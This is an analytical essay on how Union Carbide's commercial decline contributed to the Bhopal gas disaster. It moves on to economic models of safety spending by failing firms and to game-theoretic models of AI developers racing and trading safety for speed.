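On 23 October 1984, after MIC production stopped, the plant put the scrubber on standby, which meant its pumps would start only if someone switched them on. The daily checks on the caustic soda also stopped. The plant still held 183,000 pounds (83 tonnes) of MIC. The Loss Prevention Bulletin attributes the decision to put the scrubber on standby to a failure to recognise that the tanks were still dangerous.

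I see little sign that the scrubber was switched off to save money. Managers seem to have treated it as part of the production unit and shut them down together. Union Carbide's own engineers had noticed a similar problem at its Institute plant, which wasn't being wound down. In a report dated 11 September 1984, they warned that when the MIC unit there wasn't running, its tanks "tend to get less attention" and staff sampled them less often. Jayaprakash quotes the warning in *The Crime of Union Carbide 07* and writes that Institute fixed the problem within a month, but nobody did the same at Bhopal.

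Managers had even less excuse for keeping the scrubber on standby after the Sevin unit restarted on 24 November, because workers were moving MIC out of tank 611 for the next nine days. Ajay Pradhan, a plant operator, told the court that he had supplied MIC to the Sevin unit himself while the refrigeration, scrubber and flare were all out of action.

The scrubber may also have been under repair for part of this time. A plant work record produced at the trial shows maintenance from 31 October to 25 December, but according to a statement to the police, the work was finished by 25 November. Written as numbers, the two end dates differ by only one digit, so one of them is probably a copying error. The November date fits better with the testimony of Rajeev Kapoor, a chemical engineer at the plant, that the scrubber was in working order but shut down. Another witness, Suman Dey, said he tried to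 start it and couldn't.

According to Union Carbide's timetable, a supervisor started the scrubber's pumps soon after 12:15 a.m., when the tank was already rumbling. The flow meter showed no flow, though investigators later found signs that some solution had circulated. The French ministry writes that the small amount of caustic soda in the scrubber reacted with a little of the gas and was soon used up.

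#### Was it big enough?

If 40 tonnes escaped over two hours, the average flow was 20 tonnes an hour. The scrubber was designed to neutralise 3.5 tonnes of MIC vapour at 9.6 tonnes an hour, which would take about 22 minutes. Its store held 80 cubic metres of caustic soda solution, enough at the recommended strength of 10 percent to neutralise at most 13 tonnes of MIC.

| | Tonnes per hour |
|---|---|
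| Average release, if 40 tonnes escaped in two hours | 20 |
| Average release by Union Carbide's estimate, all materials | 18 |
| Average release by Union Carbide's estimate, unreacted MIC only | 12 |
| Design capacity of the Bhopal scrubber | 9.6 |
| Capacity of the emergency scrubber at Institute | 27 |

A working scrubber could have neutralised about half of the average gas flow. At that rate, its caustic soda would have run out after 81 minutes, after neutralising 13 of the 40 tonnes.

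The scrubber could have removed a larger share of the release if Union Carbide's estimate is right. The company's investigators calculated that about 54,000 pounds (24.5 tonnes) of unreacted MIC left the tank, along with 26,000 pounds of reaction products. (Amnesty International's figure of 27 tonnes is probably the same amount of MIC in American short tons.) Thirteen tonnes would have been just over half of the MIC. But the reaction products included carbon dioxide, which also uses up caustic soda. More than a quarter of the material came out as liquid and solids, which the scrubber wasn't built to take at that rate. The flow must also have peaked well above its average. The scrubber could therefore have removed a third to a half at most, and probably less.

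The emergency scrubber at Institute could handle 60,000 pounds an hour, well above the average flow at Bhopal. Jackson Browning, Union Carbide's vice-president for health and safety, said in March 1985 that if the refrigeration there failed, operators would pump the liquid MIC straight to the scrubber before the tank's safety valve opened. At full speed, this would empty a 41-tonne tank in about an hour and a half. At Bhopal's rate, emptying the tank would have taken more than four hours, and the caustic soda would have run out before a third of the MIC was gone.

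### The flare tower

The flare's main job was to burn waste gases from the unit that made carbon monoxide. It could also burn gas from the MIC tanks, either directly or after the gas passed through the scrubber. A shielded pilot flame kept it ready, and staff could relight the pilot with a device at the base.

On the night of the leak the flare was out of service because workers were repairing its pipework. The Loss Prevention Bulletin couldn't establish when this began, but a work record from the trial shows the flare's vent pipe under maintenance from 25 November to 3 December. That agrees with the French ministry's "a few days" and is close to Mokhiber's account, in which the flare closed ten days before the leak.

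According to other accounts, the flare had been out for much longer. Barry Castleman and Prabir Purkayastha, whom Jayaprakash quotes, wrote in 1985 that it had been out of service for a month, in violation of Indian air pollution regulations, and that staff routinely put out the pilot light when the plant wasn't operating, even with large amounts of MIC in the tanks. That practice probably reconciles the dates. The flame could have gone out when production stopped in late October, and the repair a month later meant that nobody could relight it. The case study's claim that Mukund put out the flare in 1983 to save coal is harder to believe, because flare pilots burn gas and the plant was still making MIC then.

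If staff did put out the pilot whenever production paused, they may have done so partly to save fuel. But the practice looks like an old habit rather than one of the cuts of 1983 and 1984, and the repair cost money.

The flare's capacity is unclear. The judgment gives a figure of 3.5 tonnes at 9.6 tonnes an hour in a sentence about both the flare and the scrubber, but the figure may apply only to the scrubber. If it applied to each, the two together could have handled 19.2 tonnes an hour, almost the average flow, until the caustic soda ran out. The Varadarajan team thought the flare couldn't have coped with the release. Its report listed the lack of facilities for "safe effective quick disposal" of unstable material among the causes of the disaster (reprinted in Sikh Heritage Education, 1985). The liquid and solids in the stream would also have been hard for a flare to burn.

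Union Carbide said less about the equipment's size, but at its March 1985 press conference its officials conceded that the refrigeration, the temperature alarm and the flare hadn't been operating. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* described these as systems that could have prevented the release or at least reduced it. Given the capacity figures, the flare could more realistically have reduced the release than prevented it.

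### How much thin maintenance explains

A shortage of maintenance workers does not fully explain why the scrubber and the flare were idle. Someone decided to put the scrubber on standby, and a larger crew would have obeyed the same instruction. But maintenance cuts could have made things worse. The scrubber repair took 25 days, if the earlier finishing date is right, which looks slow for such important equipment. The supervisor was also unsure whether the pumps were working because the flow meter showed nothing.

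The case is stronger for the flare, since Mokhiber blames the corrosion of its pipe on neglected maintenance. A crew of two is more likely than a crew of six to miss corrosion, and slower to replace a pipe. But the plant's vent pipes would have corroded under a larger crew too. Bloch and Jung say the two main ones were made of carbon steel, which nitrogen was supposed to protect. When workers sealed the tanks to push MIC out under pressure, nitrogen stopped flowing through the pipes, air got in and the steel rusted. If the flare's pipe rusted the same way, its corrosion began with the leaking pumps that led workers to use pressure, rather than with the staff cuts.

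Chemical plants have several protections because all of them are unlikely to fail at once. If each of three systems is out one day in ten, independently of the others, all three are out only one day in a thousand. At Bhopal the outages weren't independent. The end of MIC production led managers to idle the scrubber, and probably to shut down the flare, when the refrigeration was already permanently off. Plants normally repair a flare during a shutdown, but this is safe only if the tanks are empty or another system can handle a leak.

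Emptying the tanks before taking the flare apart wouldn't have taken long. After the disaster, workers restarted the Sevin unit on 16 December and had turned all the remaining MIC into pesticide by 22 December. Managers could have tried to do the same earlier, even if the plant then had to store Sevin that nobody wanted to buy.

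## Whether the cost-cutting caused the disaster

Tank 610's protections were idle, but something still had to start the reaction. Nearly everyone agrees that it was water, and Union Carbide estimated the amount at roughly 450 to 900 litres. Accounts differ on how the water got in. The cuts helped to start the disaster if short-staffed, poorly trained workers let it in by accident, but they can only have made the result worse if someone put it there on purpose.

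A prompt independent investigation might have settled whether cost-cutting caused the disaster. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development writes that the Indian government kept outside investigators away from the site and key witnesses, and that the few interviews took place more than a year later. The state government asked a judge to investigate but dissolved his commission in December 1985. *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2024) cites an India Today report from the time that government lawyers feared a finding of shared blame would reduce the compensation.

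### Water from the pipe washing

The Indian government's scientists concluded that the water came from the pipes that workers were washing that evening without a slip blind. In their account, the water backed up past leaking valves into a shared vent pipe and flowed along it to the tank. In *Impressions of Bhopal*, the chemical engineer Macleod (2014) describes the route as seven metres up and about 150 metres along. She attributes the missing blind to the cuts in maintenance staff.

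*Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility* quotes the plant's production manager as saying that the water didn't have enough pressure to travel that far. Several valves on the route should also have been closed, and some still sealed perfectly when investigators tested them over a year later. Two months after the leak, investigators drilled into the vent pipe at its lowest point and found no water.

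None of this rules the route out. Raising water seven metres takes about 0.7 bar, which is less than most household taps supply. It is less certain that this pressure could have built up, since open drains at the washing point should have relieved it. But the worker had noticed that the water wasn't draining properly, which suggests that some of it was going elsewhere. Macleod points out that the water missing from the dry pipe could have been blown out by the runaway reaction or escaped through leaking joints.

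The cuts only partly explain the missing blind. Fitting and removing blinds was dangerous because so many of the system's valves leaked. In December 1981, toxic liquid escaped while workers were removing one, and it killed Ashraf Mohammed Khan. The Loss Prevention Bulletin's anniversary issue describes how workers came to rely on closed valves instead. A fully staffed shift might also have relied on closed valves, but it would have had someone whose job was to fit the blind.

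### Union Carbide's claim of sabotage

Union Carbide alleged sabotage only after first suggesting a mistake. In March 1985 its investigators suggested that a worker might have connected a water line instead of a nitrogen line. The company's head of safety thought even this was unlikely because the connections had different colours and sizes, the Los Angeles Times reported. By the end of that year the chairman, Warren Anderson, was telling employees that a deliberate act was "the only plausible explanation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. The company later focused on a disgruntled employee. Time magazine cited a report that he might have wanted to spoil a batch of MIC after a row with his supervisor.

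*Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (Kalelkar, 1988), a conference paper, gives the fullest version of the sabotage claim. Kalelkar was a consultant at Arthur D. Little, a firm working for Union Carbide, and concluded with "virtual certainty" that the water had entered through a hose connected directly to the tank. The evidence for sabotage included a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running, apparently altered log sheets and a commotion during the tea break. Macleod calls this circumstantial and writes that everyone on the shift disputed it. The works manager, J. Mukund, showed Weisman where a saboteur could have connected a hose, but conceded that there was "no direct evidence" of one.

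Union Carbide had a strong motive for claiming sabotage. Mokhiber writes that sabotage was its only effective defence if a court held it strictly liable, meaning liable even if it had not been careless. The company's research director in Bhopal told the Los Angeles Times that Union Carbide and the Indian government both "have to say what they are saying".

One common objection to the sabotage theory is weak. S. Varadarajan, who led the Indian scientists, said the safety manuals found at the plant didn't mention the danger of water, so a saboteur couldn't have known about it. But a 1978 Union Carbide manual warned of a runaway reaction with water, and Mukund said managers routinely reminded workers to keep water away from MIC. A worker who only wanted to ruin a batch also wouldn't have needed to know that adding water could kill people.

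### A hose at the tank without a saboteur

A better objection is that the missing gauge and the hose have an innocent explanation. In *Rethinking Bhopal*, the reliability engineer Kenneth Bloch accepts that someone connected a hose near tank 610, but he thinks they did it to clean a valve.

Tank 610 wouldn't hold the nitrogen pressure that workers needed to move the MIC. Bloch argues that trimer, a solid that MIC forms on contact with rust, had jammed the tank's vent valve open. Workers routinely washed trimer away with water, unscrewing a pressure gauge to attach the hose. Before one of these washes, according to Bloch, an operator shut a second valve to protect the tank. He felt it tighten and assumed it was closed, but a plug of trimer was keeping it partly open. The water dissolved the plug and ran into the tank.

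The plant's decline plays a larger role in Bloch's theory than in the other two. There was no maintenance crew on the shift, and he believes the operator had come from the battery factory. Managers also wanted to turn the remaining MIC into pesticide before the plant's operating licence expired on 31 December. If the plant had been going to stay open, they could have left tank 610 alone until a proper crew could repair the valve.

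Still, Bloch's reconstruction was published more than thirty years after the event, and one part of it looks wrong. He implies that refrigeration was available in October 1984 until a pump seal leaked, but both official investigations found that the system had no refrigerant left. The Loss Prevention Bulletin's anniversary issue finds his theory convincing but says "we may never know" the exact route.

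Bloch's theory seems the most plausible of the three because it accounts for the hose, the gauge and the tank that didn't hold pressure. But even if Union Carbide is right about sabotage, that only explains how the water got in. The company's defence was that no safety system can protect against sabotage. This may be true of systems that keep water out, but a scrubber neutralises gas however the water got in. Union Carbide (2004) repeated the sabotage claim in a statement for the twentieth anniversary, without mentioning the refrigeration, scrubber or flare.

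### Savings made during construction

Some of the danger dated from the plant's construction. Bloch writes that the design standard called for stainless steel wherever equipment touched MIC, but that the builders used carbon steel for the vapour pipes and valves to save money and relied on nitrogen to prevent rust.

This worked only as long as the plant used its pumps, and Bloch reports that each pump's seal leaked about once every 24 days on average. After workers switched to moving MIC with nitrogen pressure, the vent pipes rusted and trimer blocked them, which is why workers were putting water into pipes connected to MIC tanks. With reliable pumps or stainless steel, they would have had little reason to do this.

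According to the French ministry, however, the original design specified stainless steel, and later modifications may have replaced some valves with plain steel. Both accounts could be partly right. Bloch's diagram of the plant as first built shows carbon steel throughout the vapour system, but this doesn't rule out later changes to individual valves.

Bloch also argues that the design made the protections depend too heavily on one another. A failed circulation pump disabled the refrigeration and the temperature alarm, and also cut off the route for moving contaminated MIC to the spare tank. Bloch therefore gives the safeguards almost no credit for reducing the risk and predicts about one toxic release in ten years. He writes that companies usually require something closer to one in ten million years.

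His estimate is probably too harsh, because the scrubber didn't need the pump and could have neutralised part of a release. He also admits he is working with hindsight. But even if an adequate scrubber had failed only one time in ten, the expected rate would have been one release every hundred years, which is still 100,000 times too high.

Bhopal's instruments were simpler than those at Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia. The economic historian Tyabji (2012) writes in *Hazard Concerns* that the American plant had computerised alarms, while Bhopal had a manual system with a single stage of protection. Managers relied on workers' stinging eyes to detect leaks, although the company's handling procedures forbade this. Cost may not explain the simpler controls. The designers specified compressed-air controls because they thought electronic parts were unavailable in India.

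The large tanks were not a cost-cutting measure. According to Tyabji, Union Carbide wanted them partly because it planned to sell MIC to other manufacturers in India and elsewhere in Asia. The parent company's overconfidence about its market left the plant with far more storage than it needed.

The company made these choices when it expected to grow, so they don't support the claim that commercial decline erodes safety. The timing is a little unclear, however. Tyabji reports that in the winter of 1978, with construction about half complete, managers were worried about cost overruns and a smaller market than they had forecast. They considered a smaller plant but decided it was too late to change. Some of the savings in construction may therefore date from a time when managers already doubted the plant would be profitable, but Bloch doesn't say when they chose carbon steel.

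Building cheaply also made the later cuts more dangerous. Carbon steel costs less up front than stainless steel, but it requires workers to keep the nitrogen flowing and the valves clean for as long as the plant operates, and a declining business is less able to keep paying for that.

### The accidents of 1981 and 1982

The plant was having serious accidents before the main cuts of 1983 and 1984. Khan died in December 1981, at the end of a profitable year. A pump seal failed in early 1982 and put workers in hospital. A union leader counted at least ten accidents during the plant's "Safety Week" that April. In October 1982 a pipe leaked a mixture of MIC, chloroform and hydrochloric acid, which burned three employees and exposed fifteen others. Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide 05* reports that people living nearby also had burning eyes and trouble breathing.

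Sources disagree on whether the pump accident came before the refrigeration shutdown of 12 January 1982. *Learning from Bhopal* dates the accident to 9 January, but the Loss Prevention Bulletin's anniversary issue dates it to 10 February, and the Bhopal Medical Appeal to 9 February. The French ministry lists similar leaks in both months, which may be the same accident counted twice. If the accident happened in February, it can't have prompted the shutdown, but an earlier seal failure could have, since *Learning from Bhopal* also records one on or before 7 January.

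The ministry's list suggests that accidents became less frequent after 1982, whereas one might expect more if the cuts had made everyday work more dangerous. It has six entries between December 1981 and October 1982, although some may be duplicates. For the following two years, it has only two people hurt in 1983 and one death in January 1984. Falling output explains some of the difference, but production fell by only 29 percent between 1982 and 1983, according to Tyabji's figures.

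The list may be missing later accidents. The plant dismissed its three most active union leaders in 1982, so fewer people were left to publicise injuries, and it usually recorded leaks as lost material. But injuries may really have become rarer, since workers who avoided the pumps were not exposed to their leaks. *Learning from Bhopal* argues that managers reduced this everyday danger by accepting a greater risk of a runaway reaction. Accident counts are therefore a poor measure of how close the plant was to disaster.

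#### The survey of May 1982

Mokhiber reports that the American engineers who surveyed the plant in May 1982 warned of "serious potential for sizeable releases of toxic materials". According to the French ministry, their findings included corroded pipes, too few pressure gauges, leaks of MIC and phosgene, and underqualified staff. The Bhopal Medical Appeal says the engineers didn't comment on basic design defects in the safety systems.

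So the plant was already dangerous before the main cuts, and its owner knew about many of the problems. This is evidence against the idea that a safe plant decayed simply because it ran out of money. Commercial decline could still have mattered by preventing repairs, since managers received the survey's list of things to fix shortly before the 1983 cost-cutting programme reduced staff and maintenance.

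It is unclear how much of the list UCIL acted on. A year later, the company claimed that the problems were "either corrected or in the process of being corrected", but union activists said it had carried out none of the recommendations. It may have carried out some. One especially important recommendation was a new nitrogen supply for the vent pipes, with alarms to warn if the flow dropped. This could have slowed the rust and reduced the need to wash the pipes with water. *Learning from Bhopal* describes the pipes as corroded and choked with trimer in December 1984, so either the plant never installed the supply or the supply didn't work well enough. There is no good evidence that managers rejected this recommendation because of the cost.

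### Would a thriving plant have had the same disaster?

A serious leak would have been quite possible even if the plant had sold all the Sevin it could make. It would still have had carbon steel pipes, leaking pumps, large tanks and neighbours living against its fence. Workers would probably still have washed the pipes with water, and managers had already stopped continuous refrigeration while the plant was profitable.

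But several things would probably have been different on the night of 2 December. If MIC production had been running, the scrubber would have been operating and staff would have been sampling the tanks. More experienced supervisors might have stayed, and a maintenance crew could have dealt with the faulty valve. Nobody would have been hurrying to use up the last of the MIC before the plant closed.

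There might also have been less MIC in tank 610. The French ministry writes that the plant was supposed to fill its 50-tonne tanks no more than halfway. Two half-full tanks would have held 50 tonnes, but the plant had 83 tonnes when production ended, because managers had decided to use up the remaining raw materials. If the plant had followed the rule, tank 610 would have held at most 25 tonnes instead of 41, about 40 percent less.

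The commercial decline therefore probably made the disaster more likely and much larger. Cost-cutting in the narrow sense was only part of this, and best explains the thin crews, the poor training and perhaps the final refrigeration shutdown. The overfilled tank and the idle scrubber had more to do with managers winding down the plant and paying too little attention to the MIC that remained.

Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia had better equipment than Bhopal's, yet company inspectors warned in September 1984 that water leaking from a condenser there could cause a runaway reaction in an MIC tank. In August 1985 the plant released another toxic chemical, and more than 130 people needed treatment. These events are limited evidence that a commercially healthy plant was also dangerous, because by Tyabji's account Union Carbide thought the West Virginia plant, like Bhopal's, was too big for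 its market.

### What one disaster can show

Bhopal shows that commercial decline can contribute to a catastrophe, and some of the steps in between. But one case can't show how often this happens. Suppose declining and thriving plants both have disasters at a rate of one in a thousand. Decline would then make no difference on average, yet the history of Bhopal could be the same.

People study Bhopal because of the disaster, and they rarely study declining plants that closed without one. Investigators also look much harder for faults after a disaster. They might have found broken gauges and too few maintenance workers at many factories that never had a serious leak, especially in the same state, where inspectors considered UCIL's plant comparatively safe.

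Macleod describes one plant that declined without such a disaster. In 1984 she worked at a fertiliser factory in Leith, Scotland, owned by the British chemical company ICI. A few months after the Bhopal leak, managers played her team a recorded speech in which ICI's chairman, John Harvey-Jones, said that if the company couldn't afford to run a process safely, it shouldn't run it. The factory later made huge losses against competition from eastern Europe. Macleod writes that ICI kept up training and maintenance while it closed the units one by one, the last in the early 1990s. She is recalling her own employer, and ICI had the example of Bhopal to learn from. But if her account is right, heavy losses didn't force ICI's managers to cut safety, because they could close the plant instead.

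## Theories of safety spending in failing firms and in trailing competitors

ICI kept up maintenance at its Leith factory through huge losses, while UCIL cut maintenance at Bhopal within about a year of starting to lose money. So losses alone don't explain whether a failing firm neglects safety. Economists have mostly looked at how much the owner stands to lose from an accident. Other theories deal with races to develop a new technology, where a firm may cut safety because a rival is close, even if the firm has plenty of money.

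### Drift under cost pressure

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that major accidents often grow out of ordinary efforts to save money and work. He pictured an organisation's working practices as moving around a space with three edges: bankruptcy, more work than the staff will accept, and unsafe work. Managers demand lower costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do things to avoid overload. Both responses tend to move practices towards the unsafe edge.

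People feel the pressure of costs and workload every day, but they often can't tell how close they are to an accident. Rasmussen thought this was a particular problem in plants with several layers of protection. If someone disables one layer, nothing happens, because the others still work. Someone in another department may then disable a second without knowing about the first. He saw this pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster in Belgium. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbours, the passengers and the timetable had each made a capsize more likely while trying to do their own jobs cheaply.

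Safety campaigns can counter this pressure, but Rasmussen expected them to work only as long as managers kept them up. He also doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt to them and use them up. He preferred to show people where danger begins and let them practise dealing with it. Bhopal's managers did the opposite when they disconnected the temperature alarms instead of resetting them.

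Rasmussen cites Bhopal as an example, and much of the plant's history fits his theory. Workers switched from the leaking pumps to nitrogen pressure, for instance, without anyone having to choose a higher risk of a runaway reaction. But some of that drift began while the plant was profitable. Rasmussen also lists Chernobyl, a Soviet state power station, among accidents he blames on cost pressure in "an aggressive, competitive environment". If the theory explains Chernobyl, it can probably explain almost any accident, which makes it hard to test.

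One could extend the theory to a declining business by supposing that as bankruptcy gets closer, managers push harder and practices drift faster. This is plausible but doesn't explain why ICI's factory resisted the drift.

A bad market may also weaken the outside bodies that hold firms to safety standards. In Rasmussen's analysis of shipping accidents, the depressed market of the 1980s left insurers and national authorities competing for shipowners' business, so they were no longer an effective check on safety. The Madhya Pradesh government's reluctance to burden a struggling employer looks similar. If this is right, a slump can reduce safety across an industry, including at firms that are still profitable.

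### How much the owner can lose

In Rasmussen's theory, people cut safety because they can't see the danger. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a firm may spend too little on safety even if it knows the exact odds of an accident. A firm is "judgment proof" when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. If it has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm, it loses only $30,000, so it has no financial reason to prevent the other $70,000.

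In an invented example, a plant spends s million dollars a year on safety, and its chance of a serious accident that year is 0.02e^(−s). With no safety spending the chance is 2 percent, and each extra million dollars cuts it by about 63 percent. An accident would cause $500 million of harm, and the law makes the firm pay for it whether or not the firm was careless.

If the firm can lose L million dollars, its expected cost for the year is s + 0.02Le^(−s). This is lowest at s = ln(0.02L), where the last dollar spent on safety saves one dollar of expected damages.

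| What the firm can lose | Yearly safety spending | Yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (all the harm) | $2.3 million | 0.2% |
| $250 million | $1.6 million | 0.4% |
| $100 million | $0.7 million | 1% |
| $50 million or less | Nothing | 2% |

The firm with $100 million to lose saves $1.6 million a year compared with the firm that pays for all the harm. The expected harm rises from $1 million to $5 million a year, and the victims bear $4 million of the $5 million. These figures depend on the formula, but Shavell proved in general that safety effort rises with a firm's assets until the firm can pay for all the harm.

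This model doesn't include profits. A firm with $2 billion that loses $50 million a year has as much reason to be careful as it did before the losses, because it could still pay $500 million. A profitable firm with $20 million has no financial reason to spend anything on safety. Losing money matters only if it eventually leaves the firm with too little to pay, and trailing a rival has no effect.

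At Bhopal, the incentive to spend on safety depended on whose assets were at risk. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, point out that firms may be able to structure themselves to protect assets from lawsuits. Under the model, Union Carbide's managers had the incentives of a much smaller company if they expected to lose only the company's stake in UCIL, but less reason to neglect the plant if they expected to pay out of the parent's own funds.

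#### Fault and insurance

The law can also make firms pay only when they have been careless. Suppose a court would accept $2.3 million a year in safety spending as careful enough. A firm that spends this much owes nothing after an accident, and in the example this is the cheapest choice for any firm with more than about $184 million to lose. Just below that level, spending drops to $1.3 million a year, and it keeps falling as assets shrink. A declining firm might therefore maintain its standards for years and then abandon them quickly.

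Insurance could help if insurers can check a firm's precautions and charge less for good ones. But the firm with $100 million may not want $500 million of cover, because four-fifths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell found that firms with too few assets buy no cover, or buy it only if they strongly dislike risk.

#### When poorer firms spend more

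Shavell assumed that safety takes effort and not money, so being careful doesn't reduce what the firm can pay its victims. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that his result can reverse when safety costs money. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, any dollar it hasn't spent will go to the victims if the accident happens. Spending that dollar on safety therefore effectively costs the firm less than a dollar, or 70 cents if the chance of an accident is 30 percent. This discount can lead a firm to spend more on safety than it would if it could pay for all the harm.

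The discount almost disappears when disasters are rare. In Miceli and Segerson's version of Beard's model, with the numbers above, the firm with $100 million still spends about $0.7 million, and no firm overspends by more than about $2,000 a year. Beard's objection is correct, but it matters little for a plant where a serious accident is unlikely in any given year.

Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, found another exception by distinguishing between preventing an accident and limiting its harm. A firm gains nothing by reducing the harm from $500 million to $250 million if it expects either amount to bankrupt it. But it still wants to avoid the accident, and may spend more on prevention than a richer firm does.

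Suppose running a large scrubber for $1 million a year would cut an accident's harm from $500 million to $80 million. A firm liable for all the harm would buy the scrubber and spend about $0.5 million more on prevention. A firm with only $100 million to lose would save just $20 million per accident by buying it, so it would go without and spend $0.7 million on prevention. The poorer firm would have a 1 percent chance of an accident each year, compared with 1.25 percent for the other firm, but its accidents would do about six times as much harm. Counting only accidents would make the poorer firm look safer.

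Bhopal's undersized scrubber looks like the kind of saving this model predicts, although it dated from before the plant's decline.

### When the plant is about to close

Much safety spending is an investment. A new pipe, for example, protects people for as long as the plant runs. Suppose a firm pays for all the harm it causes and faces a 0.2 percent chance of an accident each year, which amounts to $1 million a year in expected damages. Replacing some corroded pipes would cost $2 million and halve the chance of an accident. The repair would save $0.5 million a year in expected damages, so it would pay for itself in four years, ignoring interest. It would save $5 million if the plant had ten years left but only $0.5 million if the plant had one, in which case the firm would probably keep the old pipes.

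That isn't necessarily reckless, because a plant with one year left also has only one more year in which to have an accident. But if managers expect to close next year, and go on expecting it for five years, they will reject the repair every time, even though it would have saved $2.5 million over those five years. Union Carbide had considered closing Bhopal before it gave the order in 1984, so managers there may have faced this problem for some time.

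A firm near closure has as much reason as before to pay for precautions that reduce risk in the same year, such as operators and cooling. If the plant's short future had been the only reason for the cuts, Bhopal's managers would probably have put off repairs and shortened training but kept full crews in the MIC unit. They also cut the crews, so they must have had other reasons.

A plant's expected profits also affect how much an accident would cost its owner. Suppose an accident would cost a firm $100 million in damages and close a plant expected to earn $20 million a year for ten years. The firm has $300 million at stake, so it spends $1.8 million a year on safety and faces a 0.33 percent chance of an accident. If demand for the plant's product collapses and those profits disappear, the firm cuts safety spending to $0.7 million a year and the chance rises to 1 percent.

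Losses at a plant could reduce safety even when its owner is rich. The owner would pay the same damages for an accident whether the plant was thriving or failing, but would also lose a valuable business if the accident closed a thriving plant. An owner who already wants to close the plant would lose little from the closure itself, and so has less reason to spend money on preventing accidents.

### Managers below a target or close to ruin

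The calculations above assume that firms weigh costs and probabilities sensibly. The organisation theorists James March and Zur Shapira argued in 1992 that managers' willingness to take risks depends on what they are focusing on. Managers who are below a target, such as last year's profit or a rival's sales, take bigger risks the further behind they are. But managers who are thinking about the firm's survival become more cautious as the firm gets closer to ruin. A failing firm could therefore take more risks or fewer. So could a successful one, since managers far above their target may take more risks because a loss would still leave them above it.

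It isn't obvious how this applies to safety, because a safety cut, unlike an ordinary gamble, saves a known amount of money now and adds a small chance of disaster. Suppose cutting the safety budget would lower a firm's chance of bankruptcy this year from 20 to 15 percent but raise its chance of a ruinous accident from 0.2 to 1 percent. The total chance of ruin would fall from about 20 percent to about 16 percent. A manager who cares only about the firm's survival would make the cut, even though it makes an accident five times as likely.

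The leader is an obvious target for a trailing developer. March and Shapira's theory predicts that a well-funded developer will take more risks as it falls further behind. If it starts running out of money, its managers might become more careful about expensive bets, such as training a very large new model, but still cut the safety budget to save cash.

### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

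Each team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e, called "enmity" in the model, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

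If all teams know each other's capability, the leading team wins. It can keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to 1.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1, the follower has 0.8, and e is 0.5. If the leader took full precautions, its score would be 0. The follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.8, which would be worth almost 0.8 points to it, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader win. So the follower cuts its safety level, and the leader has to cut too.

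They stop cutting when the leader reaches 0.4, because the follower then has nothing to gain by going lower. To beat the leader, the follower would have to go below 0.2, which would give it less than 0.2 points. If it accepts defeat, it gets 0.2 points on average, because the leader has a 40 percent chance of success and that success is worth 0.5 points to the follower.

| Leader's lead | Leader's safety level | Level the follower would have to undercut | Chance of disaster |
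|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

In this model, the race is most dangerous when the teams are level. A leader with a large enough lead can take full precautions, and a follower that far behind gains nothing by reducing its own. So a developer slightly behind is more worrying than one far behind, largely because it forces the leader to reduce precautions too.

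The follower is still less careful than the leader. In the example, its safety level has to stay at about 0.2 so that it is ready to overtake. Otherwise, the leader could raise its own safety level above 0.4 without losing its lead. The follower's carelessness does no harm in the model because only the first AI matters. That would be a poor assumption for today's AI industry, where the second and third developers also release powerful models that could cause accidents.

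The results change if each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and e at 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with 0.9 chooses 0.6. Weak teams cut safety more because they expect to be behind. This version may be closer to real competition between AI developers, who often keep their best models private for a while but can usually learn a good deal about their rivals from public releases.

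Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with the same level of enmity (e) and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities.

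### Who cuts more in later models

Later researchers kept the choice between speed and safety but changed who bears the risk and how often firms can choose. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that follow safety rules spend more and advance more slowly, while those that ignore the rules risk a disaster of their own. More recent models distinguish more clearly between leading and trailing developers.

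*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, at an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the states are nearly level and neither fears a catastrophe enough to pause, both race. If one has a larger lead, it may pause while the trailing state races because it still sees a chance to overtake. Both pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough.

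Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. In the "pacing equilibrium", the leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, but the follower always develops at full speed. If the danger is low, both firms race.

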